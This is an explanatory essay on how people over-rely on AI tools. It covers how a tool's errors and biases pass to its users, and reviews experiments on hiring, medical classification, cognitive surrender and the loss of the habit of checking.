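One purpose of accountability is to give people a reason to be careful, which makes their claims more believable. Test results can make a tool's output more believable too. Nobody needs to hold a thermometer accountable for its readings, because someone has checked them against a known temperature. But test results only support answers to questions like those in the test, and people ask chatbots many questions that nobody has tested.

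Accountability also lets people contest a decision and seek a remedy, which they need however accurate the tool is. A patient wrongly refused treatment needs a person or an institution to appeal to. The doctor, the hospital or the supplier therefore has a reason to take responsibility for the decision, but this doesn't justify the doctor rejecting advice that is probably right. The doctor owes the patient the best available decision, which may mean following the tool.

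### When the average hides a minority

Premise 1 of the argument for pre-emption refers to "this kind of question", and a tool may be excellent for patients in general but poor for patients like the one being treated. Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 10,000 patients and it is wrong about 2% of them. Its error rate is 1% for the 9,500 in the majority and 21% for the 500 in a minority that its training data barely covered. In both groups, the doctors catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs.

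| Policy | Errors in the majority | Errors in the minority | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Review everyone | 508 | 62 | 570 |
| Review only the minority | 95 | 62 | 157 |

Doctors who know only the tool's average error rate of 2% should always follow it if they want to make the fewest mistakes, but they will then pass on all 105 of its errors about the minority. If they know the separate error rates and can tell who belongs to the minority, they can review only those patients, just as the lender could check only the self-employed. Reviewing that group is justified if the doctors' catch rate is above 19%. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust.

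The choice is harder when the doctors can't tell who belongs to the minority, perhaps because the relevant trait isn't in the file. They must then follow the tool for everyone or review everyone. Reviewing everyone prevents 43 errors in the minority but adds 413 in the majority, so following the tool gives clearly higher expected accuracy. Someone who finds a 21% error rate unacceptable for any group will need a further standard, such as a limit on each group's error rate. Schemmer and colleagues allow for such legal and ethical requirements alongside performance.

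Knowing who belongs to the minority won't help if the doctors miss most of the same things the tool misses. If they catch only 10% of its errors about these patients and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs, their review leaves 114 errors, compared with 105 if they follow the tool. Following the tool is therefore more accurate even for the minority, and by the standard of expected accuracy, doctors who do so are not over-relying on it. But minority patients still face 21 times the majority's error rate. The hospital made a mistake in choosing to use the tool for patients it serves so badly, and they need a different test or a specialist who knows their condition.

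## How a tool's bias passes to its users

In the hospital example, doctors who reviewed every result made more mistakes than the tool did alone, but they narrowed the difference in error rates between the two groups of patients. The tool's error rate was 20 percentage points higher for the minority than for the majority. After the doctors' review, the difference in wrong decisions was 7 points. That difference follows from the shares e, f and r, which determine how much of a tool's bias will reach the people it assesses.

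### Why the two biases multiply

The share of wrong final decisions, e × f + (1 − e) × r, is equal to r + e × (f − r). Suppose f and r are the same for two groups and only the tool's error rate e differs. Subtracting one group's share of wrong decisions from the other's then gives

gap in final errors = gap in tool errors × (f − r).

For the hospital's patients, that is 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.07.

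The gap in tool errors may come from data bias, such as too few examples of one group. The factor f − r depends on the users. If they copy every output, f is 1 and r is 0, so the whole gap reaches the final decisions. If they ignore the tool and their own mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, f equals r and none of it does.

Take a tool that is wrong about 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Its users let 80% of its errors through (f = 0.8) and spoil 5% of its correct outputs (r = 0.05). The table shows the result, and what two remedies would change:

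| | Wrong decisions, group A | Wrong decisions, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8.75% | 20% | 11.25 points |
| Tool's error rate for group B cut to 10% | 8.75% | 12.5% | 3.75 points |
| f halved to 0.4 | 6.75% | 12% | 5.25 points |
| Both changes | 6.75% | 8.5% | 1.75 points |

Correcting the tool does more to close the gap than improving the users' judgement. But group B gets slightly fewer wrong decisions when the users improve (12% rather than 12.5%), and group A benefits too. An organisation that looks only at the gap would miss this.

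Because the two factors multiply, each remedy narrows the gap most when used without the other. Correcting the tool narrows the gap by 7.5 points if users accept 80% of its errors, but by only 3.5 points if they accept 40%.

### A biased tool and equally good candidates

Bias transmission occurs when a tool's systematic error reappears in its users' decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured it in hiring. They recruited people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the four qualified candidates were White and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive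 participants.

Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was either neutral or biased. The moderate bias matched the preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed them. The severe bias recommended every candidate from one side and none from the other. The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios. For the better-paid jobs, the results were:

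| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people chose more White candidates than others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed a moderately biased tool so closely that their choice rates did not differ significantly from the tool's. When the bias was severe, they resisted it slightly. The results were similar for the lower-paid jobs.

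The 90% figure needs careful reading because anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to include at least one from each group. "More White candidates" therefore means both White candidates and one of the others. If people chose that way 90% of the time, a White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. The ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. The moderate bias gives a ratio of 0.71, which is also below the threshold.

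The participants were not professional recruiters, and most had little or no experience of hiring. They always did the scenario without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with later scenarios. But neither is likely to explain why choices moved in opposite directions depending on whom the tool favoured.

Participants who followed the tool did not obviously make a mistake. Forty other people had rated the work histories beforehand, and for each job Wilson and colleagues used the four with the most similar ratings. An employer who interviewed the recommended candidates would therefore have lost little or nothing in merit. Participants had to leave out one of four seemingly equal candidates, and a computer's suggestion is a reasonable way to break a tie if one has no reason to think that it depends on race. Because no choice was clearly wrong on merit, the share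 f cannot be calculated for this experiment.

The choices violated a different standard, that equally qualified people should have an equal chance whatever their race. A tool that breaks every tie in favor of the same race fails that standard even if each decision looks harmless. The employer would also find the bias hard to notice, because the people it hired would perform as well as those it turned away would have.

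Matching the candidates also limits what the experiment can show. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to choose between its advice and a clearly better applicant. People might overrule a biased tool more often when applicants differ more. The result applies best to choices between similarly qualified applicants, which are common when many qualified people apply for the same job.

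A low opinion of the tool gave participants only limited protection from its bias. When the tool was severely biased against White candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for the better-paid jobs. How much people say they trust a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much it affects them, as with the radiologists who rated "AI" advice lower but followed it anyway.

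### Errors that outlast the tool

Wilson and colleagues' participants could see the recommendations when they chose. If people also learn a tool's bias, removing the tool will not be enough to undo the damage. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people do, using an invented disease. Participants saw images of supposed tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and classified each one by its more common colour. Mostly dark samples indicated disease for half of the participants, and mostly light samples did for the rest.

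A simulated AI labelled the samples for some participants. It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. People could see the right answer without much difficulty. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those working alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten samples, and those with the AI misclassified 2.21.

In the second experiment, the researchers switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples. People who had used it still misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. The bias also spread to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover. Former users put 58% of these in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for people who had always worked alone.

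A third experiment tested whether practice would protect people from the AI's errors. Participants who first classified 40 samples alone got 7% of the critical ones wrong, which shows that they had understood the rule. Once they had the AI's recommendations, their error rate rose to 37%. Those who started with the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% wrong without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At the end, about 81% of all participants reported having noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, which means that many copied it despite noticing that it was fallible.

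In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 86 first-year and third-year medical students. They use "bias transmission" only for errors that people make without the tool, and "automation bias" for errors made while it is running. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) then moved the AI's mistake from the mostly light samples to the mostly dark ones and found the same effect. Their study was mainly about warnings, which reduced the inherited errors. The table leaves out the participants who had both a warning and the AI.

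| Participants | Errors on the critical samples with the AI | Errors after its removal | Errors by people who never had it, same later phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment of 2023 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students, 2025 | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment of 2026 | 35% | 24% | 6% |

The medical students kept most of the AI's bias after they stopped using it. Their error rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of their classmates in the control group while they used the AI, and still 25 points higher without it. On the ambiguous half-and-half samples, 76% of their answers followed the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the control group.

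Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for errors that persist. People who have been reading labels may need time to start examining the samples again, and their errors should then fade with practice. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, such as "40% dark is enough to count as positive". The half-and-half samples favour the second explanation, because someone who had just stopped paying attention would have no reason to classify a new kind of sample in the direction of the AI's bias. Individual error rates varied widely, so each explanation may be true of some people.

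On samples that the AI had always classified correctly, medical students who had used it made almost no errors after it was removed, while those who had not used it made errors on about 2%. The difference is tiny because the task left so little room to improve, but it suggests that people can learn from a tool's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

How long these effects last is unknown, because the unaided samples came in the same session as the assisted ones. The medical students in the 2025 study also never learned which of their answers were right. A trainee radiologist who picks up a bad habit from a tool may later see biopsy results that contradict it, but many other users, such as recruiters, rarely get such a correction. The students' interest in medicine did not protect them, but the task required no medical knowledge, so the study can't show how well a doctor's expertise would.

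### From people to a program and back

The AI in those experiments had an invented bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a real human bias through a trained program to new people. Fifty participants each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 judgements. The program answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups, which were also evenly split.

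The program exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. If a picture gives no clue to its label and 53% of all labels are "sad", the best strategy is to guess "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It labelled every group sad. When they used accurate labels with the same slight excess of "sad", the program's bias stayed at 3 points. Noisy data can therefore turn a small bias into a large one, so random mistakes in training data don't always cancel out.

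Fifty new participants then worked with the program. For each group of faces, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56% of the time on average, and 61% of the time in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copied it.

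The bias did not grow when other people replaced the program. People who studied the original judgements answered "more sad" 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the program, and those who then worked with these answers showed no significant change.

Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the program, but in only 17% when told that the program was a person. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with people, but in 32% when told that those people's answers came from an AI. These results suggest that people defer more to computers than to other people, whereas the experiment with physicians and X-rays found that the stated source had no significant effect on accuracy. The label may matter more to someone who has glimpsed 12 faces for half a second and has little other information than to a physician who can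 examine an X-ray and draw on their training.

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether an accurate algorithm could improve people's judgement. Participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points on average raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The researchers measured equally strong effects from the two algorithms, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

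The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing some of these pictures. The share choosing a White man rose from 32% to 38%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. As in the other experiments, nobody tested whether the change lasted.

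### When users treat the groups differently

The multiplication formula assumes that users are equally likely to let through an error about either group. This may be wrong if people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. To test for it, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

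The stated source of the advice made no significant difference in either experiment, so the researchers found no automation bias. Selective adherence is better understood as a prejudice that advice from any source can bring out. The researchers found no selective adherence when they later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They suggested that a recent scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

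If selective adherence occurs, even a tool with equal error rates can produce unequal decisions. Suppose a tool's error rate, e, is 10% for teachers in each of two groups, and r is 0.05 for both. School officials accept 50% of its errors about the majority and 80% of its errors about the minority. The majority then receives 9.5% wrong decisions and the minority 12.5%. An audit comparing the tool's error rates would miss this 3-point gap, which equals e × (0.8 − 0.5). Lowering the tool's error rate for everyone would narrow the gap, but the gap can't be fixed by equalizing error rates that are already equal.

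The hiring experiment suggests the opposite. Wilson and colleagues used a reaction-time test to measure participants' unconscious associations between race and status, and asked about their conscious beliefs. Neither predicted their choices. People followed the AI about as closely when it contradicted common stereotypes as when it matched them.

One group showed the opposite of selective adherence. Participants who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when its severe bias matched stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias was easier to recognise. The result comes from an exploratory analysis of participants' own ratings, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. Together, the two lines of research show that f may differ between groups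 in either direction. To find out the direction among its own staff, an organisation has to measure f separately for each group.

### Recruiters who corrected part of the bias

Unlike laboratory participants, who work briefly on unfamiliar tasks, professional recruiters know the work and can look for other candidates if they dislike the tool's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI tool has shown them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search, and they may use the list or skip it. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

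Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, here women's selection rate divided by men's. For each vacancy, they took as many names from the top of the tool's list as the recruiter had contacted, to see whom the tool would have selected alone.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
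| Recruiters who used the AI's list and then searched themselves | 0.854 |

The hiring experiment is consistent with this, although recruiters who used the biased tool produced a more balanced result than the tool alone or recruiters without it. For the vacancies in which recruiters used the tool's list, its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, or 0.290 short of equality. The candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, still 0.209 short. Selecting from the recommendations removed little more than a quarter of the imbalance. Much of the improvement came from candidates the recruiters found afterwards in their own searches, who had a ratio of 0.876.

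The site hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so it is unclear how recruiters could correct a gender imbalance. The ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates whose summaries the recruiters saw to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. Closer reading may partly explain this, since a full CV may reveal a good candidate whom the tool ranked too low. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse list, consciously or not, and other details in a CV could hint at gender. The data do not show which explanation is right.

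Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of" their parts. This is their weakest finding, because recruiters chose when to use the tool. The tool's lists were more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used it (0.710) than across all vacancies (0.699), which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 where they didn't. Differences between the vacancies may therefore explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854.

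The comparison between recruiters and the tool is firmer because it can be made on the same vacancies. The ratio was 0.854 for the people recruiters contacted and 0.710 for the tool's top suggestions. Even this difference does not prove that qualified women lost out because of the tool's bias. The ratio counts everyone in the database, qualified for the job or not, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it.

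The recruiters may have followed the tool less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did because their task was different. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could search the whole database, so accepting a recommendation did not mean rejecting an equally good candidate. They could also judge candidates on real differences. A tool's bias probably passes most easily to users who have a short list, little time and no strong reason of their own to prefer one candidate.

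### When decisions become training data

Many organisations train new versions of a tool on recent records, which include decisions that people made with the old version. If the old version influenced those decisions, its bias could pass back into the training data and grow with each round. Whether it grows depends on how much the tool exaggerates the bias in its data and how much of the tool's bias its users adopt.

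The experiment with sad faces allows a rough calculation. The first participants were biased by 3.1 points and the program by 15.3, about five times as much. The new participants picked up 6.3 points, about 41% of the program's bias. One round therefore multiplied the original bias by

5 × 0.41 ≈ 2.

If a second round worked the same way, the bias would double again. But if the program had only reproduced the bias in its data, each round would have multiplied the bias by 0.41, shrinking it from 3.1 points to 1.3 and then to 0.5. A loop amplifies bias only if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1. In a real organisation, users' own prejudices may also add new bias in every round.

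Researchers have observed some parts of this loop directly. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, biased human judgements produced a biased program, which then changed the judgements of new people. Wilson and colleagues also observed biased programs changing people's hiring choices. Vicente and Matute showed that the change can persist after people stop using the tool, at least for the rest of a session.

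The claim that users pass bias back to the tool is still an inference. Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they never retrained the program on the judgements of people it had influenced. The other laboratory studies used simulated tools that did not learn. Kaya and Bogers suspect that Jobindex's tool learned its imbalance from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. They did not test this, and the company did not retrain the tool during the 27-month study.

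Jobindex shows how a tool's bias could feed back into its training data. Its tool learned from the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted. A woman whom nobody contacts cannot reply, so the data will never show that she would have been interested, and nothing in it would lead a retrained tool to rank her higher. A company could test whether the bias grows by training one copy of its tool on decisions people made with it and another on decisions they made without it, then comparing the two. Jobindex already has both kinds of record, but a fair test would have to choose at random which vacancies are handled with the tool.

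## How users lose the habit of checking

A tool's error reaches the final decision only if the user accepts it, and most users have nobody to tell them when to check. Catching errors therefore depends largely on the critical reflex, the habit of questioning an output without being prompted. This requires noticing that something may be wrong, being willing to make the effort to find out, and trusting one's own judgement enough to act on the answer.

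Users can lose the habit of checking while keeping the skill. Suppose a manager tells a loan clerk that the credit tool has misread some of the payslips in her files and asks her to find the mistakes. She finds 90% of them within minutes. On an ordinary day nobody tells her to look, so she doesn't open the payslips and finds none of the mistakes, and more training in reading payslips would not help her.

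A less extreme case shows how the parts combine. When the tool is wrong, something strikes her colleague as odd 30% of the time. He follows it up in half of those cases, finds 90% of the errors he looks for, and overrules the tool on 80% of the errors he finds. The share of the tool's errors that he corrects is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.108,

or about 11%. Perfect skill would raise that only to 12%, whereas following up every suspicion would double it to 22%.

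Someone who had lost the critical reflex would check too little with a familiar tool and also elsewhere, for instance when trying out a new tool or reading a colleague's spreadsheet.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to describe adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They also consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors.

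The evidence comes from three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one question. The seven questions were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but simple arithmetic shows that it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

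The first experiment compared 238 people who had the AI with 121 who did not. In the third experiment, everyone had the AI except on one randomly placed question. Some of them also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
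| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was correct and about 15 points below it when the AI was faulty. The second experiment added a 30-second limit per question, which lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under this limit, people who used the AI at least twice were 71.3% accurate when it was right and 12.1% accurate when it was wrong.

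When participants in the three experiments consulted the AI and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They consulted it in only about half of all trials. In the first experiment, they opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions for which the AI had a wrong answer ready, and accepted that answer 79.8% of the time. Counting all such questions, whether or not participants opened the chat, they accepted the wrong answer on about 42%.

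Even that figure overstates the AI's effect, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Of every 100 people who consulted a faulty AI in the first experiment, about 80 accepted its answer and at most 20 got the question right. Had they done as well as the group without AI, 46 would have been right. On that assumption, the AI led about 26 people to miss a question they would have got right, and the other 54 or so who accepted its answer would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the acceptance rate.

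Another problem is that Shaw and Nave classify the answers without recording how much anyone thought. They count every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful correction as offloading. A person who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the AI agreed would therefore count as having surrendered.

The results with pay and feedback are better evidence that willingness was part of the problem. Participants' unaided accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%, although nobody had taught them how to solve the puzzles. Many evidently could do better when they made the effort, though feedback may also have alerted them to the trick. They also rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without pay and feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Participants received the money and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered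 more.

However, pay and feedback did not clearly reduce the damage from a faulty AI. Participants without them scored 11.7 points lower with a faulty AI than with no AI, while participants who had them scored 18.7 points lower. The difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

### Was it a mistake to surrender?

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since people may be right to defer to a statistically superior system. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that surrendering to the AI makes sense and saves time when the AI is right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) also concedes this for well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

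The concession applies even to their own experiment. The AI was right about half the time and people working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would have lost nothing by always following it. People with the AI averaged about 51% across the two kinds of trial, which means that access to a sabotaged assistant slightly improved their scores. But participants who had pay and feedback, and so were prepared to think, gained nothing from an assistant this unreliable. They got 63.3% right with the AI and 64.2% without it.

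Participants' confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, it averaged 77.0% with the AI and 65.3% without it, a rise of about 12 points, while accuracy rose by about 5. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each question, people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

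False confidence matters because doubt usually prompts people to check. Nave told The Capitol Forum that people start thinking deliberately when the incentive is strong enough or when they suspect their first answer isn't good enough. If a fluent explanation removes that suspicion, a user may never consider whether checking is worth the effort.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

A different team, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), came close to an independent test of cognitive surrender. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the language model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of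 the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. The result was much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 on average. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and rated it at 76. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy without AI, but far exceeded it when a wrong AI answer was available.

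Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct. The researchers also gave the questions to leading chatbots, which failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A person used to such chatbots could reasonably expect a right answer about a cartoon turtle. The study shows that people follow bad advice, without establishing that they were foolish to trust it.

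The experiments with money are more informative. When participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining, they consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. In one experiment, the share of correct answers with AI rose from 11% to 16%, though the same payments made no difference to people working without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. This fits the idea of a weakened critical reflex, but the recovery was small. Even when paid for accuracy, people with AI declined only 8% of the questions in that experiment, compared with 41% for people without it.

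Neither set of experiments shows people losing a habit over time, because both compare people who had the AI with people who didn't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliance changes from one conversation to the next. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

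When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn whom to trust, even after four misleading conversations in a row. The assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

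Reliance also tended to be high from the start, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This complicates the idea that careful users gradually become complacent as an assistant succeeds. Many people may start out with little suspicion of a chatbot, perhaps because they have used other chatbots before. Five conversations are too few to rule out a slower decline in checking, but they suggest that users who have stopped questioning an assistant can quickly start again if they are shown the right answers.

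### After the AI is gone

If relying on a tool weakens a habit, some effect should remain after the tool is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised trials. The researchers recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,058, after excluding those who failed an attention check or could not do the basic task.

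In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, which one group solved alone. The other group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second trial repeated this with a test of basic ability beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, so those given the AI had it for roughly ten.

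| Unaided problems at the end | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial: after AI help | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions, first trial: no AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second trial: after AI help | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, second trial: no AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading: after AI help | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading: no AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. In each trial, people who had used AI solved fewer problems, and skipping accounts for about half of the shortfall. The first trial probably exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. The second trial fixed this fault, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was not statistically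 significant in the second trial, but it was in the other two.

Ten minutes can hardly make an adult forget fractions. Three other explanations are more plausible, and they have different consequences.

The first explanation is missed practice. People without AI had just worked through a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they were warmed up for the last three, unlike people who had copied answers. If this is right, the AI group lost no ability they had before, and a few practice problems should let them catch up. Missed practice explains the extra wrong answers well, but it explains skipping only if people skip problems because they look too hard.

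Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that users' expectations change. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may come to feel that two minutes of arithmetic is unreasonably long. They add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do alone. If they are right, AI help could weaken two parts of the critical reflex, the willingness to make an effort and the trust in one's own judgement.

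Alternatively, participants may have resented losing a helpful AI assistant without explanation, and they had no financial incentive to try. The second trial also gave the comparison group a sidebar and removed it at the same point, but that sidebar held only solutions they had already seen, so losing it would not have bothered them much. Paying participants for correct answers at the end would help separate these explanations, because payment should overcome resentment or impatience but can't make up for a lack of practice.

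How people used the AI seems to matter, but participants chose how to use it, which weakens the evidence. In the second trial, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI. The few who had the assistant but reported not using it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to explain that gap, so the groups probably differed from the start in ways that three easy test problems had not revealed.

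These trials also did not measure the critical reflex itself. The AI gave correct answers throughout, so participants had no errors to catch, and after it was removed they had no output to question. Giving up on a fraction problem and accepting a doubtful credit score are different behaviours, though both avoid effort. Nobody has shown that people who give up more often after using AI also accept more doubtful output.

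### Surveys of people who use AI regularly

Surveys cover longer use and real work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in office and professional jobs. Respondents with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Some of the barriers to critical thinking they mentioned concern the reflex to check, such as being unaware of a need for it, lacking time or not seeing it as their job. They also mentioned a lack of skill, in that they did not know how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field.

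Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students who used AI most reported the least reflection, the least need to understand their coursework and the least critical thinking. This link was similar for students with more and less experience of AI. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. The exact figures are less clear than the pattern, because some of the printed margins of error do not contain their estimates. The estimate for need for understanding, for example, is −0.21, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34.

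Neither survey can show that AI use caused a decline, because each questioned people only once and so couldn't measure change over time. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that everyone in Lee and colleagues' sample used AI at least once a week, so that survey also had no non-users for comparison.

People who dislike effortful thinking may also be more likely to rely on AI in the first place. Imagine 100 students, 50 of whom enjoy puzzling things out and 50 of whom don't. Suppose 10 of the first group and 40 of the second become heavy AI users. A survey would then find that 20% of heavy users enjoy puzzling things out, compared with 80% of light users. The difference would look like damage from AI, even if AI had changed none of the students. Shaw and Nave found some evidence of such self-selection. In their first experiment, people who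 said they enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less.

Another factor, such as a dull course or an impossible workload, may cause both heavy use and low engagement. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causation, although they write of "effects" elsewhere.

Self-reports are also hard to interpret, because people can't report missing a check that never occurred to them. A careful worker who remembers every lapse may score herself lower than a careless one who notices none. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thought. They also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have examined it and judged it good enough. And since it can be sensible to check a reliable tool less, people who accurately report checking less don't necessarily have worse judgement.

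### From one session to several years

The experiments show that many people question an answer less when an AI supplies it. In the Liu trials, people also did worse in the minutes after the AI was taken away, and in two of the three trials they gave up more often. No study described here followed the same users for months or years and measured whether they still checked. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

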